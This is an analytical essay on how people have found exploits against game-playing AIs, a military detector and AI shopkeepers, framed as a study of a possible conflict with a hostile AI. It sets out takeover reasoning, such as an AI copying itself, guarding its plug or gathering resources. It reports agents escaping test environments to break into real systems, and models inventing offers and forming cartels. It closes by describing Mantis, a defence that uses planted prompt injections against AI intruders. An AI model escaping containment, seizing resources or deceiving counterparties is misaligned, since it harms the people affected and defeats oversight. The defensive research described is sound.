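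In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, at a casino in Pittsburgh. The Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015) describes them playing from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m., then often staying up for hours to study the day's hands for weaknesses in Claudico's play. Jason Les, one of the four, told Business Insider, in *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, that Claudico called with too many bad hands from the small blind, where a raise would be normal, which revealed when it was weak. He added that a player can exploit a computer without worrying how ridiculous the strategy looks.

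The professionals finished $732,713 ahead of Claudico, or about 91 mbb, but Spice and Watts, who announced the result for the university and the casino, reported that the lead fell just short of statistical significance. Claudico was built in the same general way as the programs that LBR beat by more than 3,000 mbb. LBR never faced Claudico in these tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the professionals won only a small part of what could be won against Claudico.

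Libratus, from the same university, played 120,000 hands against four specialists in January 2017 and won by 147 mbb. Each night it computed better responses to up to three of the bet sizes the professionals had been using against it.

### Edge against luck

How long does an edge of 147 mbb take to show? If a player wins e big blinds per hand on average and single results vary with a standard deviation of s, then after n hands the expected lead is n · e and the spread of the total is s · √n. The lead grows faster than the luck. For large n,

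**chance of being ahead after n hands = Φ(e · √n / s)**

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Brown and Sandholm report 99.98% statistical significance for Libratus's win over 120,000 hands, which puts its average win about 3.54 standard errors above zero. The standard deviation of a single hand's result was therefore 0.147 × √120,000 / 3.54, or about 14.4 big blinds. That is almost a hundred times Libratus's average win of 0.147 big blinds per hand.

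| Hands played | Ahead with an edge of 147 mbb | Ahead with an edge of 3,000 mbb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 58% |
| 60 | 53% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| 26,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 120,000 | 99.98% | Over 99.9% |

With the same spread, the professionals' lead of 91 mbb after 80,000 hands against Claudico gives x ≈ 1.8, a little under the usual significance threshold of 1.96, which agrees with the announcement. With an edge of that size, they needed about 67,000 hands, most of the two-week match, to be 95% certain that what they had found would outweigh the luck of the cards and put them ahead.

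These figures assume that hands are independent, which is only roughly true because both sides adapted during the Libratus match. Brown and Sandholm state the same assumption. The normal approximation works well over thousands of hands but poorly for one, because most hands end in a small pot and a few in a huge one. The 50.4% figure should therefore be read only as close to a coin toss.

The spread also depends on who is playing. DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, with a margin of error of 220, which implies a spread of about 24 big blinds. With that spread, an edge of 147 mbb would need about 71,000 hands. LBR tends to play large pots, and the error margins in its tests imply a spread of 17 to 25 big blinds. That would raise the 60 hands needed for an edge of 3,000 mbb to roughly 90 to 190.

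The 147 mbb figure comes from the raw chip count. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* puts the final lead at $1,766,250, and dividing that by 120,000 hands and a $100 big blind gives 147 mbb. The organisers reduced luck in the dealing. Carnegie Mellon University explained before the match that the professionals would play in pairs, with one receiving the cards that Libratus held against the other. If the significance figure was calculated from single hands, as the assumption of independence suggests, then 14.4 big blinds is the ordinary standard deviation per hand, and the mirrored deals made the true significance somewhat higher than 99.98%.

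Statistical methods can remove much more luck from a measurement. AIVAT, the method used for DeepStack, estimates how much each card and each of the program's random choices helped or hurt, and subtracts the total. This cut the standard deviation by 85%. One professional, Martin Sturc, finished his 3,000 hands about 1,500 big blinds ahead of DeepStack, yet the adjusted estimate puts DeepStack slightly ahead of him. Researchers can use the adjustment to learn in fewer hands who is better, but it doesn't help a player who needs to win actual chips.

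### Measurements from 2026

Exact figures still come mainly from toy games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) computes best responses for Leduc poker and the even smaller Kuhn poker. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a program for the full no-limit game through four days of self-play, letting it learn its own bet sizes instead of choosing from a fixed list. LBR lost 1,623 mbb to it, but a bigger loss for LBR may only mean that LBR plays badly against this program, not that the program is safer than DeepStack. Over 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the program led by 13.5 mbb, give or take 36.7, so even that many hands could not settle which of the two was better.

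Language models now play poker too, but the published tests measure how much they win or lose, not how exploitable they are. In Provost, Ilenic and colleagues' *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), the best of the models tested in March lost 160 mbb to a program that plays close to equilibrium. GPT-4 had lost 1,362. Provost and colleagues call the models "likely highly exploitable" because they mix their actions too little. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could infer what it held. The benchmark can't measure this weakness because its program doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's habits.

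*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play each other over 900,000 hands with mirrored deals. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 466 mbb on average, but again nobody trained an opponent to exploit it. These models date from February or earlier, and *PokerSkill* (2026) has since reported expert-level play by language models. Nobody seems to have published an exploitability figure for any of them yet. Cost may be one reason, since GPT-5.4 cost about 38 cents per hand in the March benchmark, and for every bet LBR considered, it would have to ask the model about all 1,326 possible holdings.

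Small samples still produce misleading results. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot. A small model, Qwen3-4B, won 1.5 big blinds per hand, ten times Libratus's edge over the professionals, while GPT-5 lost 0.7 per hand. Over 100 hands, luck alone typically moves the average by about 1.4 big blinds per hand, so the ranking is very little evidence of which model plays better.

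### Which kind would a conflict offer?

A poker exploit gives a player an average edge per hand, but luck can outweigh that edge until the player has played many hands. The cyclic attack on KataGo, by contrast, usually wins a single game. We can compare the two by dividing the average result by its standard deviation. This ratio is about 0.006 per hand for the professionals' edge over Claudico and about 0.2 for LBR's edge of 3,000 mbb. The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which gives a ratio of 2.9 per game if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

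Even someone who knows exactly how a terrible poker player plays can lose a single hand to them. Against the program that always calls, whatever its cards, the best response is to bet everything on about half of all hands, and it still loses a quarter of those bets. Someone who had to stake everything they had on one such hand would have a one-in-four chance of losing it all.

John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought poker was closer to life than chess. "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception," he said, in a remark that Moravčík and colleagues quote. If he was right, a conflict with an AI would involve a lot of hidden information and chance, and many weaknesses would give only a small edge each time. That edge might still add up over a long conflict made up of thousands of minor contests, such as attempts to break into computer systems.

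An exploit would have to last long enough to pay off. At the Libratus match's pace of 6,000 hands a day, an edge of 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand takes more than four days to become 95% reliable, and Libratus was repairing its strategy every night.

Research poker also gives players fresh chips for each hand, so they cannot go broke. Suppose instead that a player with an edge of 147 mbb had a single stack of 200 big blinds, no way to replace it and an opponent with unlimited chips. By the usual approximation for gambler's ruin, the chance of eventually going broke would be exp(−2 × 0.147 × 200 / 14.4²), or about 75%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the edge and the spread of results stay the same as the stack shrinks. Reducing the risk to 5% would take more than ten stacks. A side that cannot recover from an early defeat may therefore never benefit from a real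 edge.

Defenders with only one chance would need a weakness like the one in Go, where exploiting it once is usually enough to win. They would also have to know beforehand that they had found such a weakness, because their first attempt would be their only test.

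## Can a weakness be found without repeated play?

The number of attempts it takes to find an exploit is separate from the number of times a player has to use it before it reliably outweighs luck. For a small edge in poker, outweighing luck takes tens of thousands of hands. The cyclic attack on KataGo usually has to work only once, but finding it took a long automated search.

People who started looking for an AI's weakness only after a conflict began might get a single attempt. Matches played between people and video-game programs from 2017 to 2019 give some idea of how often one attempt succeeds, because thousands of people took part and the organisers counted the results. These programs are a poor guide to what AI can do today, but few later events have let so many people openly try to beat one system.

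### Dota 2, one against one

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. The game can also be played one-on-one, and in August 2017 OpenAI entered a program that had learned this version mainly by playing against itself.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports results totaling 26 wins in 27 games over five days for the newest version of its program against current or former professionals. The one loss was to Pajkatt, who bought a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. He lured the program into a fight it predicted it would win, then healed himself. The program was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played an opponent who bought the wand early. Pajkatt found this weakness within three games, and OpenAI fixed it by adding his purchases to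 the program's training.

Several professionals predicted that Sumail, the best one-against-one player, would work out how to beat the program. He lost 6–0 to Thursday's version and called it unbeatable. He then won two of three games against Wednesday's version, which had just beaten another top player 10–0.

OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament try to beat the program by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

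- **Luring the creeps.** Creeps are the weak computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base. A player could get dozens of them to chase their hero around the map while the program's defensive tower slowly fell.
- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items made the player's hero fast enough to get an early kill. The player then had to use that head start to get a second one.
- **Landing early attacks.** A very good player could kill the program's hero at the start by hitting it with three to five long-range attacks in quick succession.

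The last of these took so much skill that it is closer to good play than to an exploit. OpenAI did not report how many games people won, so their success rate is unknown. Most of the professionals played between two and ten games each, in front of an audience or OpenAI's staff. The visitors had the advantage of far more attempts between them, and it didn't matter if they looked foolish.

### OpenAI Five and the public

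OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, played the five-against-five game with a restricted set of heroes. It lost to two professional teams in August 2018. It beat the world champions 2–0 on 13 April 2019, after eight times as much training.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that beating the champions once does not prove that a program can handle everything people might try. To find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could consistently beat OpenAI Five, they opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April. In this event, Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won all but 42, which it lost to 29 different teams.

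Many of those wins were games that the human side abandoned. Berner and colleagues count 3,140 of these, some abandoned right after the two sides had picked their heroes. Without them, the program won 4,075 games and lost 42, so people won 1.0% of completed games, compared with 0.6% of all games. The best estimate of the success rate is probably somewhere in between, because the abandoned games include some where a team tried and quit when it was losing, and others where a team quit before play began and so hardly tried.

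According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win came after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the event. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and says some people accused them of cheating.

Ten of the 42 losses were to a single team, which repeated the same strategy. OpenAI Five was at its best in large group fights, so the team avoided them and attacked along separate paths. The players killed the program's creeps before they could reach the team's base, which made the buildings there much harder to destroy. They also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said some of the program's weaknesses came from hand-written parts that further training would not change, but the program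 could still learn to deal with invisibility.

Brockman also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed opponents have. The ten wins don't contradict him, since the strategy seems to have needed a skilled and coordinated team. But Arena lasted only 78 hours, and nobody trained a program to beat OpenAI Five, as researchers later did against KataGo. People had failed to find KataGo's weakness without such a program, so Arena is weak evidence that OpenAI Five had no simple exploit.

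### AlphaStar and the changing opponent

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player builds a base and an army and tries to destroy the other's. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Both played Protoss, one of the game's three races, which was MaNa's speciality but not TLO's.

Neither player met the same opponent twice. DeepMind had trained a "league" of hundreds of agents, which were versions of the program with their own strategies. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company drew agents "without replacement" from the league's least exploitable mixture, so no agent played twice. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) confirms that the two professionals faced 11 agents in 11 games, including a later game that MaNa won.

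Changing agents makes it hard for an opponent to learn from a defeat. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program has three agents, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, and uses each for one round. Each agent is as exploitable as possible, but an opponent who meets the rock agent first and plays paper in the next round will tie or lose, because the next agent plays paper or scissors. A weakness found in one game is useful in the next only if all the agents share it. TLO described this difficulty in a post that Fortune (2019) reproduced, saying that AlphaStar played nothing like a human and that he was facing an opponent "you have no previous experience with".

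MaNa won a live game in January 2019 against a new AlphaStar agent, which DeepMind had trained for only seven days. Unlike the earlier agents, it had to move a camera around the map to see what was happening, as people do. *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* (Shamus, 2019) describes how MaNa won. As AlphaStar's large army advanced on his base, MaNa flew two units into AlphaStar's base and started doing minor damage. AlphaStar turned the whole army round. MaNa flew his units out, waited for the army to leave again, and came back, and AlphaStar repeatedly responded by turning its army round.

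Korzekwa considers three explanations for AlphaStar's loss to MaNa: the agent could not cope with the camera, it had not trained for long enough, or AlphaStar had been easy to exploit all along and MaNa had now worked out how. He favours the first two, because the agent seemed worse at handling events in distant parts of the map, and because agents with about as much training had lost 94% of their games against those that beat MaNa in December. But he could not rule out the third, partly because people who later played AlphaStar online saw it make similar mistakes, such as trapping itself in its own base or sticking with failing tactics. The loss is therefore not good evidence that MaNa had learned from his five defeats.

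The final version of AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, but it played online under anonymous accounts, so people who wanted to study it could not. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that these matches "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". In DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

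DeepMind had also done some of the searching itself. Its league included "exploiters", agents that looked for weaknesses in the main agents so that the main agents could learn to correct them. Vinyals and colleagues report that the exploiters aimed at the main agents did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. A developer who does this removes the weaknesses that are easiest to find, so a later opponent will usually have to search for longer.

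### When one encounter was enough

Search cost and use cost vary independently across these cases:

| Exploit | What the search took | How much use it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic attack on KataGo | 2,223 GPU-days of automated training | Usually one game |
| Professionals' edge over the poker program Claudico | Days of play, with study at night | About 67,000 hands |
| Early magic wand against OpenAI's 2017 program | At most three games | One game |
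| Split attacks and invisibility against OpenAI Five | Part of a 78-hour public event | One game at a time; the team won ten |
| Raids on AlphaStar's base | Part of one game, after five losses to other agents | Several raids in that game |

MaNa and Pajkatt show that a person can find a weakness with very little repeated play. MaNa did it within a single game because the game contained many small encounters. Each raid risked only two units, he saw at once how AlphaStar reacted, and AlphaStar reacted the same way the next time. A long conflict might offer similar chances to experiment if early failures were small and the AI did not adapt.

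Both men were also experts who tried something they already understood. Human players commonly use small raids to distract an opponent, a tactic they call harassment. Nobody had a comparable reason to try building a ring of stones against KataGo. One encounter is therefore most likely to be enough when the AI's weakness resembles something people already know how to exploit.

In one case, people found a weakness through knowledge of the game alone. At a public match in August 2018, OpenAI let the audience choose OpenAI Five's heroes for the third game, and the audience deliberately picked a bad combination. OpenAI (2018) reports that the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play started, and that it lost. The audience did not need to practise against OpenAI Five because they knew which heroes worked badly together, but they could use that knowledge only because OpenAI let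 them choose the program's heroes.

### The chance of success in a single attempt

The Arena results allow a rough calculation. If each game is an independent attempt that succeeds with probability p, then

**chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Humans won 42 of 7,257 games, a rate of 0.58%. At that rate, a single attempt would almost certainly fail, but 459 attempts would have about a 93% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9942^459). People would need 120 attempts for an even chance and about 516 for a 95% chance.

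By this calculation, people had only a 7% chance of losing all of the first 458 games, so the first win came later than expected. This could easily be bad luck, but it would also fit players sharing what they learned and getting better as they searched.

The attempts were not independent. The 42 wins went to 29 different teams, but independent attempts would have spread them across about 40, since there were more than 3,000 teams and most played only a few games. A team that won 0.58% of its games would have to play about 1,700 games to expect ten wins, and there was time for only about 100 games of 45 minutes, even without breaks.

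One reason is that the winning players were highly skilled. According to GamesBeat, the players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of about 6,500, while OpenAI's figures from 2017 put 58% of all players below 3,000. Another reason is that teams could copy each other. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so every team played the same version, and teams repeated whatever had worked. Players also discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. The 42 wins may therefore reflect only a few separate discoveries.

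This affects what extra attempts are worth. Suppose that one team in a hundred can beat the program in 58% of its games and that the other 99 can never beat it. A game played by a randomly chosen team still has a 0.58% chance of success, but the chance of finding a win in about 459 games now depends on who plays them:

| Who plays | Chance of at least one win |
|---|---|
| 459 teams, one game each | 93% |
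| 46 teams, ten games each | 37% |
| One team, 459 games | 1% |

Many attempts are much more useful if they come from many people with different skills and ideas. Defenders with time for only one attempt would do best to give it to a team that can already win, but they would need earlier games to identify that team.

### Searching before the conflict

A conflict might happen only once, but people could search for a weakness for years beforehand, so the low odds for a single attempt matter less. An AI that millions of people use every day is exposed to many more odd situations than OpenAI Five was in one weekend, and some users deliberately try to make it fail. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in ten million, and people have 100 million conversations with the system each day. Users would come across the flaw about ten times a day.

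Such a search is more productive against identical copies. In Arena, a trick that worked for one team could work for any other team able to carry it out, because they all faced the same program. Copies of a single network also controlled OpenAI Five's five heroes. If a hostile AI consisted of thousands of copies of one model, an exploit found on one copy would probably work on most of the others. The AI could counter this by running many different versions, as in the league behind AlphaStar, so that each exploit works against only a few of them.

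Recent studies of language models suggest that a hostile AI's mistakes might be familiar even if it were a different model from the one people had been using. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer. In one set of tests, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

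*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Although at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If k forecasters have equally large errors and every pair has the same correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. For these three models, that is about 1.2 independent forecasts. The study gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and at 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent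 forecasters. The comparison is loose because the human range comes from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone makes all sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction.

These results make it more plausible that people could learn about one AI by testing another. But they concern ordinary mistakes rather than exploits that an opponent sets up on purpose. The evidence of transfer between Go programs is more direct for those exploits. Accurate models resemble each other most, so an older or weaker public model may reveal less about a far more capable one than the high correlations suggest. Shared errors could also hinder defenders who use AI tools to look for a hostile AI's weaknesses, because the tools might have the same blind spots. The Colombian result suggests that consulting more models would not necessarily solve this.

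Ordinary use also reveals some weaknesses much more readily than others. People find flaws that show up in the tasks they bring to a system, such as writing, coding or answering questions, and these flaws may have little to do with how it would behave in a conflict. Exploits that take many steps are hard to find by accident. If an exploit needs 20 specific steps in order, and a user who isn't looking for it takes each one 10% of the time, the chance of completing it is one in 10^20. At 100 million conversations a day, users would need a trillion days on average to find it. A deliberate search can do much better if there are signs of progress along the way, which is one reason to add planned testing and exercises to everyday use.

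Public discoveries also reach the developer, and perhaps the AI itself. OpenAI's staff read about OpenAI Five's weaknesses where the players did, and in 2017 they responded to Pajkatt's win within days. A group searching in secret could avoid alerting the other side, but would lose the large, varied crowd that makes public searching effective.

Finally, people may face a different version of the system from the one they studied. OpenAI (2019) reports that the April 2019 version of OpenAI Five won 99.9% of games against the August 2018 version. A higher win rate does not prove that the old weaknesses were gone, and KataGo's developers have found the cyclic weakness very hard to remove. Still, the first repair to KataGo stopped the original attacking program until researchers trained the attacker further. Anyone who had saved the original attacker for a single decisive game would have lost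 if that game came after the repair.

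## What changes when no rules limit the moves?

When people and attacking programs beat KataGo, OpenAI Five and the poker programs, the rules of the games helped the winners in four ways.

- **A known list of moves.** The program attacking KataGo could check every possible reply.
- **Known starting positions.** Both sides begin a game with equal resources, or with a handicap they have agreed on. Nobody turns up to a Go match and finds that the opponent has owned half the board since last year.
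- **A referee.** After the pass attack, KataGo had no way to dispute the score.
- **An opponent who cannot leave or alter the board.** KataGo could not add an extra row of points, bring in a second program or switch off its opponent's computer.

Even the bet sizes that older poker programs handled badly were legal, so a designer could have listed them all. Nobody could list every possible move in an open-ended conflict.

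### Small worlds and large worlds

The American statistician Leonard Savage drew this distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out modern Bayesian decision theory. In a small world, a decision-maker can list every state the world might be in, every available action, and the result of each action in each state. If p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is how good the result of action a is in that state, the best action is the one with the highest

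**expected utility of a = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)**

where the sum runs over all the states. Go, chess and poker are small worlds almost by definition, however many positions they contain. In a large world, any list leaves something out. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory there.

A made-up example shows what goes wrong. A sentry program starts by treating "a person is approaching" and "nobody is approaching" as equally likely. It learned from people walking, and it detects a human shape in 99% of such cases and never when nobody is approaching. It assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 20 to missing a person. A cardboard box now approaches, and the program detects no human shape. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person is approaching is 0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1), or about 1%. The expected loss is about 0.2 for ignoring the box and 0.99 for raising the alarm,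 so the program ignores it.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 99% figure doesn't apply to people inside boxes. A faster computer would reach the same wrong answer sooner. The program needs a third state, "a person is hiding in something", which the calculation doesn't supply. A more general AI might think of that state for itself, so the number of possible states depends partly on who is considering the situation.

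### Both sides can leave the board

Having no rules helps the weaker side because it can do something the AI has never encountered. A person who has no chance against Stockfish at chess can still unplug the computer. The weaker side also needs to find only one option that the AI overlooked.

But the AI has the same freedom. It could copy itself to another computer beforehand or pay someone to guard the plug, which are moves outside the contest the humans had in mind. AI agents have already acted outside test environments that were supposed to confine them. In July 2026, according to an August investigation by the evaluator METR, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test went beyond their assigned task and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three more cases, in which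 a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Removing a rule helps whichever side can think of the newly allowed moves and has the means to make them. A far more capable AI would probably be better at thinking of such moves, so people would have to rely on having more means. One well-known argument holds that this would be enough for people to win.

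### Hoel's argument from resources

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines an AI 100 times smarter than people at every kind of problem and argues that it would still lose. If it plays chess with only a king and pawns, a casual player beats it. If a great StarCraft player gets a 30-second head start, Hoel thinks the human would probably win consistently, because thinking faster doesn't speed up the AI's side of the game. He adds that intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, since noise and missing information make prediction harder, while numbers and position matter more.

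His last game is "Conquer the World", in which a lone agent must defeat every nation on Earth without dying. He compares it to a StarCraft match in which the AI starts with one unit and humanity's bases cover the whole map. He thinks no strategy wins this game consistently, and that an intelligent AI would know that.

Hoel is right that starting conditions can outweigh skill. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in a handicap game, and OpenAI Five lost when the audience chose its heroes.

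A simple model of combat shows how much numbers can matter. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester assumed that every unit on a side destroys enemy units at a constant rate. If one side has A units, the other has B, and each of the first side's units is q times as effective as an enemy unit, the first side wins when

**q · A² > B²**

With q = 100, one unit facing 1,000 has no chance, because 100 is far less than 1,000 squared. But the side with better units starts to win once it has more than a tenth as many as its opponent, or about 9% of all the units. Real conflicts follow this formula only loosely, and an AI that is 100 times smarter need not have units that are 100 times as effective. Still, in the model, a side with an overwhelming lead can lose it while holding most of the resources.

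Hoel's argument therefore applies only while people hold the resources, and nothing in an open-ended conflict guarantees that they will. Even in his chess example, a player can gain material by promoting a pawn to a queen. An AI could earn resources, steal them or persuade people to provide them, and it need not act alone if it can run copies of itself.

Two readers made related objections under the essay. One thought it more likely that people would hand over their decisions to AI until they were helpless without it, which would put people in the no-win position. The other pointed out that a plan that works in any weather doesn't require a forecast, which answers Hoel's question of how an AI could conquer the world if it cannot forecast the weather. The same reader still doubted that an AI would try, because finding a safe niche is easier than ruling the world.

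People have begun to give AIs control of resources on a small scale. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the AI-testing company Andon Labs gave an agent $21,000 and let it hire staff and order stock for a café in Stockholm. By May the agent had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a later shop that was also losing money. Both AIs were poor managers, but neither had to outwit anyone to get a budget. A hostile AI might start with far more than Hoel's single unit if people had already put its predecessors in charge of businesses, computers or weapons.

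### Marines against a detector

*Squad X* was a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to give small infantry units better sensors and autonomous machines. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes one of its tests in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days with a group of Marines, training a robot to detect people. The Marines then made a game of beating it.

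In Business Insider's retelling, the Marines put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to get close enough to touch it without being noticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, giggling, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, they worked out how to beat it in a day.

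They did this without a copy of the program to query or a second AI to search for weaknesses. They had watched the robot learn from people who moved normally, and presumably guessed that it would miss people who didn't. The tricks seem to have come from general knowledge of how the detector learned and a willingness to look silly.

The robot was an easy opponent in other ways. It only had to decide whether a person was there, so it had no need to treat a giggling box as suspicious. A human guard would have walked over to look. A general AI that can describe a whole scene might also notice something odd, even if it had never seen anyone hide that way. The Marines' success is good evidence that people can improvise against a narrow system, but much weaker evidence that they could do so against a general one.

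### Customers against an AI shopkeeper

*Project Vend* (2025) tested a general-purpose AI in a setting where people could try almost anything. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make it misbehave from the start.

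Anthropic reports that employees soon found they could get discounts from Claudius just by asking. They talked it into many discount codes, then persuaded it to lower other people's prices to match. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. After an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. It lost the most money by buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

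Some of Claudius's losses had nothing to do with manipulation. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also refused requests for dangerous items and instructions, so the employees succeeded mostly where Claudius was trying to be accommodating.

In the second phase, Anthropic switched to the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, gave Claudius better tools for tracking customers and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The newer models, better tools and compulsory checks all helped, as did employees growing tired of asking for deals.

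Anthropic also added a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Larger studies of language models have found similar correlated errors.

Determined people could still fool both AIs. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius believed the claim, mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should have the job, and announced that a colleague called Mihir was now in charge of the business.

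Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both versions. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the AI into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock. They used fabricated PDFs and fake board minutes to convince it to stop making a profit and to sideline Cash, according to Particle News. In a game, a referee would have thrown out the forged minutes, but here Claudius had to judge for itself whether the board had met.

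Later models seem much tougher in business, though the evidence comes from simulations. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5, given $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine, finished with an average of $11,182 over five runs in July 2026. In a separate contest, three models ran competing machines and could email one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell water below $2.15, then priced its own at $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5. Management never intervened, so in practice the contest had no referee. Sol came first with about $7,400, just ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000.

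Claude Fable 5 also deceived others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it invented a cheaper rival offer while negotiating with a supplier, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claudius lost money because no rule required people to deal honestly with it, and a year later newer models were using the same freedom.

Opus 5's loss to the false pact shows that a strong 2026 model can still fall for a trick the first time, but another AI devised that trick. Nobody seems to have repeated the newsroom test with such a model, so it is unclear how much harder these models are for people to manipulate.

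Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful, which led it to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Project Vend is therefore limited evidence about conflict. A hostile AI might still believe forged documents, but it would have much less reason to give people things because they asked.

### Text planted for AI intruders

Defenders can also exploit an AI that is clearly hostile to them. A language model that breaks into a computer has to read what the computer sends back, so a defender can plant text in that output. If the model mistakes the text for instructions, it may abandon its attack. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and criminals more often use it against helpful AI assistants.

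In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built a defence called Mantis, which sets up fake services that look easy to break into. When an AI intruder breaks into one, the service replies with text that a human operator would not see on the screen. The text either sends the AI into an endless maze of fake folders or leads it to expose its own machine to the defender.

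Researchers tested Mantis against three attacking agents, mostly running GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice computers. They chose computers that were very easy to break into, because an intruder who quickly finds the real weakness leaves the defence little time to work. Without Mantis, the most capable agent succeeded in at least 90% of attempts. With Mantis running, the agents succeeded less than 3% of the time overall, and Mantis achieved its own objective in about 95% of runs. When Mantis failed, it was usually because the intruder couldn't break into the fake service and moved on to a real one.

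Mantis was often effective within about five rounds, and it worked without information about which model it was facing. The agents also kept going through folders with thousands of entries, which would have made a person suspicious. But the researchers had chosen the planted text after finding out what worked on such agents, and the agents had no information about Mantis. Pasquini and colleagues accept that informed attackers could learn to avoid the fake services or filter out the text.

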